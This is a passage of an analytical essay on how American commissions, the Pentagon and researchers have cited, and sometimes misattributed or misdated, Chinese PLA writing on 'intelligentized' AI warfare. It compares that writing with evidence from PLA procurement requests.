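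In Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology?* (2019), Kania said AI appealed to the PLA partly "because it has fewer legacy systems". A military buying its first modern command network can design it around AI instead of adapting old systems. This is a reasonable argument for why China might catch up, but it does not show that China was doing so. When the reporter looked for a hard measure of progress, the researcher Jeffrey Ding suggested an unpublished study of military patents, but the article included a warning that patents were not a perfect indicator.

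### From testimony to strategy

Kania testified to the US-China commission again in June 2019, and the more influential National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) later used that testimony as its source. The NSCAI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, advised Congress and the president on AI and defence. A January 2021 draft of its report mentioned "intelligentized" war as one of several names for a new way of fighting, alongside the American terms "algorithmic" warfare and "mosaic" warfare. Mosaic warfare is a Pentagon research agency's idea of splitting a force into many small parts that commanders can quickly recombine.

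The draft accurately attributes the Chinese term to "China's theorists". In a note to the same sentence, the commission made a stronger claim, that the PLA "has developed a warfighting concept" in which battle networks fight each other and superior algorithms are "a determinant of victory". The note cites only Kania's 2019 testimony and no Chinese text. Li Minghai had made a very similar claim about algorithms five months before she testified, so the note may well derive from writing like his. Readers of the draft could not tell whether the concept came from the Central Military Commission or from a university teacher's newspaper essay.

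The NSCAI released its final report on 1 March 2021. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes the report's forecast that future war "will pit algorithm against algorithm", which is close to both the draft and Li's "algorithm game". But NSCAI's official summary of the chapter, *AI and Warfare*, argues for an American force ready for AI by 2025 without mentioning intelligentized war, so the commission did not need the PLA's theory to make its case.

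Some of the commission's claims were as strong as those in PLA Daily. In the draft, it warned that American forces without better AI systems and concepts than their opponents' would be "outmatched and paralyzed by the complexity of battle". Most Chinese writers who warn about falling behind argue only that a force needs AI. The NSCAI argued that a force needs better AI than its enemy, which is close to claiming that an AI lead wins battles. Yet the same chapter begins with the observation that armies have historically gained most from new technology by adopting it well, not by inventing it, which implies that a country could lead in AI research and still lose.

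The NSCAI was also concerned about the use of AI in battlefield decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had raised similar dangers in PLA Daily the previous year. But the commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones".

The Pentagon's annual reports on China have also used the concept. *DOD's 2021 China Military Power Report*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the 2021 edition's list of "intelligentized" ideas, including "attrition warfare by intelligent swarms" and "cognitive control operations". It also quotes the Pentagon's statement that the Academy of Military Science has a mandate to make sure PLA doctrine takes full advantage of AI and autonomous systems.

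The Academy's mandate shows what an institution has been ordered to do, but the list of ideas could have come from individual theorists, and the quoted passage names no PLA text. "Attrition warfare by intelligent swarms" closely resembles the "wars of attrition of swarms" that one writer predicted in the party newspaper Study Times. If the phrase came from an essay of that kind, the Pentagon made one person's forecast look much more official by printing it near a statement about doctrine.

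The Pentagon has since emphasized two other concepts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites the Pentagon's view that "system destruction warfare", the PLA's established aim of disabling an enemy's combat system, is probably the main theory behind the PLA's way of war. The paper describes "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps to find the weak points to hit, as the PLA's "core operational concept". These concepts fit the official Chinese documents better than talk of a new age of war does, because in them AI serves a plan that the PLA already had.

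The US-China commission went furthest. The first recommendation in its 2024 report was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The recommendation cites no PLA text, but the commission received evidence about the PLA that year, including testimony from Stokes (2024), of the Center for a New American Security. His notes cite Xi's 2017 report to the party congress and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study.

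Both are good sources on the PLA's interest in AI, but neither supports a race to AGI. Both predate ChatGPT, and Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's article on AGI had not yet appeared when the commissioners made their proposal. The PLA had published almost nothing about AGI by then, so the commissioners could not have based their proposal on its writing. They may have had other reasons, such as the speed of progress at American companies.

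### How an article becomes a policy

*The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) presents an individual officer's forecast as a government statement. Bariiev, of the University of Warsaw, writes that "the Chinese MoD" (the defence ministry) stated in 2016 that combat would speed up until it reached a singularity. He then quotes a passage about people giving up most decisions to machines, but his footnote names the author as Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

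The footnote matches Kania's almost word for word, so Bariiev probably took the reference from her report. Chen's article appeared on China Military Online, a PLA news site, and Bariiev may have mistaken the article's publisher for its author. Bariiev also credits Paul Scharre with the term "battlefield singularity", although he cites Kania's report of that name, for which Scharre wrote the preface.

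The passage came from a teacher at a command college, and it shows that the PLA let its staff publicly discuss the possibility of handing most battlefield decisions to machines. If China's defence ministry had said the same thing, it would have been announcing that the PLA expected this to happen. That would be a startling policy, and it would contradict the many PLA Daily articles that give the final decision to a human commander. Bariiev uses the passage to support his view that China is closer to the singularity than any other great power. Even a real ministry statement would be weak evidence for that, because governments can predict things they are far from achieving.

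More careful analysts make a milder version of the same mistake. Bassler and Noon write about the ambitions of "Chinese military strategists" and then, a sentence or so later, about what "China believes". Bresnick writes that the Chinese government and strategic community are confident AI could help the PLA catch up, and gives Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi as an example. Liu was senior enough to be a good example, but he made his best-known remarks on the subject as a delegate to the legislature. "China" is convenient shorthand, and more precise wording takes more space. Kania needed a footnote to explain what she meant by "the PLA".

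The Washington Times (2019) presented an essay by Li Minghai in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily as a plan. On 30 January, its reporter Bill Gertz wrote that the newspaper had outlined how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI in future wars. Gertz did name Li, Li's university and the newspaper. But he wrote that Li had called AI a key "war-winning mechanism" *for China*, and that China planned to win by shifting to a competition between algorithms.

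The quotations in the same story do not support this. Li writes that "the force that enjoys algorithm superiority" will predict the battle better and choose the best way to fight. He is describing any force, including the American one, not announcing that China plans to gain that superiority. A "winning mechanism" in PLA theory is not specific to one country.

The one real battle in Gertz's account was also foreign, a Russian operation in Syria in late 2015. According to the essay, ten ground robots and a drone led an attack there that killed 70 fighters. The most alarming weapon in the story, a beetle-sized drone that recognizes a face and pierces the skull, closely resembles the fictional one in *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released in 2017. Li may have been describing foreign technology he had read about, but Gertz's readers would have taken it for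 a list of Chinese projects.

Li's essay in effect makes recommendations, since a National Defense University teacher who explains how future wars are won obviously wants the PLA to win them. It would have been fair to report that an influential PLA instructor was urging his colleagues to think about algorithms. But "plans to deploy" implies orders, money and a date, and the quoted passages contain none of these.

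### The missing mention in 2017

Analysts can get both authors and dates wrong. Takagi writes that Xi mentioned intelligentization three times at the October 2022 party congress and that the concept "was not mentioned at the 19th Congress in 2017". But Xi's 2017 report called for faster "military intelligentization" (军事智能化).

The official English translation may explain the slip. The phrase there is "speed up development of intelligent military", so a search for "intelligentization" finds nothing.

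PLA writers had been explaining intelligentized warfare for five years by 2023, so the 132 PLA Daily articles Takagi counted from that year look more like continued writing on an established subject, with ChatGPT as new material, than a rush to respond to Xi. Takagi chose 2023 because it followed Xi's remarks of October 2022, and his account would lead a reader to think that Xi had just introduced the idea. The earlier start undermines that explanation for the number of articles but does not affect the count itself.

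The error also makes the party seem to have moved later and more suddenly than it did. That could matter to a planner estimating when PLA programmes began. In 2026, a weapon started in 2018 might be entering service, while one started in 2023 might still be a prototype.

### Each side cites the other

Kania showed that PLA researchers had closely followed the Third Offset and other American programmes. Americans then cited the PLA's interest to justify new programmes of their own. Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset as deputy secretary of defense, became vice-chairman of the NSCAI. He had therefore helped to inspire some of the Chinese writing that his commission later mentioned, at second hand, as evidence of a new kind of war.

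After the NSCAI closed, Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. The group's *Offset-X* (2023) proposes a strategy for keeping the American military ahead of China's. Its name recalls the earlier offsets, and its opening chapter partly covers the PLA's theory of war. Chinese officers could now cite *Offset-X* as proof that the United States is building an AI force, even though Americans wrote it partly in response to Chinese officers.

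This makes agreement between the two sides weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a general thinks AI is as likely as not to transform war, and consults experts who are right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. If a Chinese expert says it will, the general should now be 80 per cent sure. If an American expert has independently reached the same conclusion, the general should be about 94 per cent sure. But if the American is only repeating the Chinese expert, the general should still be 80 per cent sure.

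American officers have their own tests and wars to learn from. Work said in May 2017 that AI might change even the nature of war, a view he could have reached without the PLA. The NSCAI's summary shows that its argument does not depend on the Chinese theory either. The PLA's writings probably helped American reformers more by adding urgency than by supplying ideas.

If the PLA builds drone swarms because it read about American ones, American ships will still need a defence against them. *China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs article by the CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, reports PLA requests that looked "strikingly similar" to an American project for linking sensors and weapons across the services. It also compares the PLA's orders for cheap drones to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of them. The researchers expect some of these similarities to lock the two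 countries into a rapid cycle of competition, and they recommend that Washington experiment and buy faster, which is advice Chinese readers could borrow too.

### What published texts can show

The Chinese articles are still useful despite these mistakes, because open texts are good evidence of what the PLA teaches and what its editors approve. Kania also talked to PLA academics, including some from the National Defense University, and learned that instructors knew the concept and that some were beginning to teach about AI's effect on future war. The university's 2020 textbook later gave the subject a larger place, so in this case the early writing and conversations were a good guide to what officers would study.

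Reading many articles also protects against being misled by one. Takagi read widely and found that Chinese theorists often discussed the weaknesses of AI, much as American writers do. He had started from a suggestion by some American experts that the theorists overlooked these weaknesses, and someone who had read only Li Minghai might agree. Takagi's finding corrected a common foreign belief about the PLA, and his wrong date for Xi's remarks doesn't affect it.

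The errors of attribution are also easy to prevent. Bariiev could have used the name in his own footnote, and Gertz could have kept Li's "the force that" instead of writing "China". It is harder to find out whether the PLA acts on what its writers recommend. To do that, analysts have examined what it tries to buy.

### Checking the texts against purchases

Probasco and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set, and a model to translate each one. They read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese when they analysed the requests on command, intelligence and targeting.

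Kania's report listed five groups of uses that the PLA was pursuing. The table compares her list with what the CSET researchers describe in their study and in *Foreign Affairs*, which provides a rough test of her report.

| Use that Kania listed in 2017 | What the CSET researchers found |
|---|---|
| Unmanned systems, including swarms | Requests for large numbers of cheap drones, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once |
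| Combining data and analysing intelligence | Requests for tools that bring together news, maps and reports from several sources |
| Simulation, wargaming and training | AI that simulates battlefields and models an opponent's behaviour |
| Information warfare | Tools to detect network intrusions and make deepfakes |
| Support for command decisions | Requests for software to help with targeting, planning and strategic decisions |

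All five appear, so the Chinese articles were a fair guide to what the PLA would later want. But this was not a hard test. Kania herself noted that the list was close to American priorities, and someone who had read only Pentagon plans could have predicted most of it.

Her forecasts of how the PLA would differ from the American military are more revealing. She thought it would emphasize command more, while the Americans concentrated on immediate, tactical uses. The requests give this some support, since the PLA wants not only the usual targeting and planning tools but also systems that follow world news and predict political tension and social unrest. The CSET researchers contrast these with American projects, which focus more on planning and managing forces.

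Kania also thought the PLA might be more willing to take people out of the loop, but the purchasing requests are much less helpful for judging this. A program that recommends targets looks the same in a purchasing document whether the commander will consider its advice carefully or approve everything it suggests, because that depends on orders and habits that suppliers don't need to know.

Probasco and her colleagues found that most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems, but these would be unlikely to appear in public notices meant partly to attract companies new to military work. The PLA could be running much larger programmes in secret. The small budgets therefore do not show that its leaders think AI is unimportant, nor do they support the idea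 that the PLA is staking everything on it.

The figure of 9,000 requests is also easy to misuse. The researchers counted requests for anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, including virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so readers cannot compare their results with Takagi's percentages to see whether the PLA buys for each task in proportion to how much it writes about it. A request shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a company delivered it or that it worked.

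The purchases are closer to practice than the essays, but they are also harder for outsiders to verify. The researchers do not cite individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and instead invite readers to contact them. This is understandable, but it means that a sceptic who can look up Li Minghai's essay cannot easily look up the request for a system to control 80 aircraft.

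Purchasing documents are also weak evidence of motives. In their February study, Probasco and her colleagues wrote that the PLA views decision software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. A month later in Foreign Affairs, the same three researchers wrote that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI for this purpose, which is better supported. They also wrote that Beijing expects the side with better AI to gain a "major advantage" in future wars. That is a fair summary of what many Chinese strategists think, though the researchers could not have learned it from a request for image-recognition software. The researchers themselves expect technological advantages in this competition to be short-lived.

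The evidence is strongest where a request names a particular product. In April 2026, as a U.S. House committee prepared to discuss new limits on China's access to AI chips, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used the PLA's documents to argue for tighter controls. The February study had found PLA units looking for advanced American-designed chips. A request for such a chip shows that the unit wants one, whatever its officers believe about the future of war. It does not show whether controls would stop the unit from getting one or from managing with a Chinese substitute.

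Civilian companies matter because the PLA does not have to invent most of its AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA draws on civilian AI. In 2017, Kania expected the PLA to do this but to face "considerable obstacles", because it preferred to buy from state defence firms and private ones struggled to meet its standards. Probasco and her colleagues, citing earlier CSET research, report that the range of suppliers has since widened. Chinese practice has therefore moved in the direction that official plans announced.

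### From buying to using

It is much harder to learn how far AI has spread through the PLA's units. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025), of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concludes that outsiders cannot measure this accurately because there is no reliable, systematic information. She finds AI most visible in unmanned systems. PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, but she thinks it is a long way off. The main obstacles, according to these researchers, are unreliable systems, bias, political risk, and a shortage of good data and skilled people.

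This finding is compatible with the many requests for decision software, because a program that ranks ten targets is far simpler than the "command brain" that PLA writers imagine directing a whole campaign. A unit can order a target-ranking program with a six-month deadline. To build a command brain, the PLA would need data on large wars. Nouwens reports that it hopes to produce some of this data through simulation, which would also give its officers practice.

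Training could provide another check, since an army that believed in intelligentized war would practise for it. But much of what foreigners know about PLA exercises comes from PLA Daily, so it is not independent of the theory articles. The newspaper's complaints are probably more reliable than its praise, because editors have little reason to invent units that fail to use their new equipment. Zhang Xicheng, for example, complains that some units still plan as if for mechanized war.

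The CSET researchers add that, as the war in Ukraine has shown, an army that builds drones must also train operators quickly, plan attacks and avoid shooting down its own machines. Much of the data the PLA needs, such as enemy radar signals, is also missing from the internet.

Nouwens suggests that if Chinese civilian organizations start to use AI successfully for comparable decisions, analysts could treat this as an indirect sign of how soon the PLA might do the same. This would be most useful for logistics and maintenance, where a military depot has much the same problems as a large delivery company. It would be less useful for command in battle, because a delivery company seldom has an opponent who feeds it false information and destroys its vehicles.
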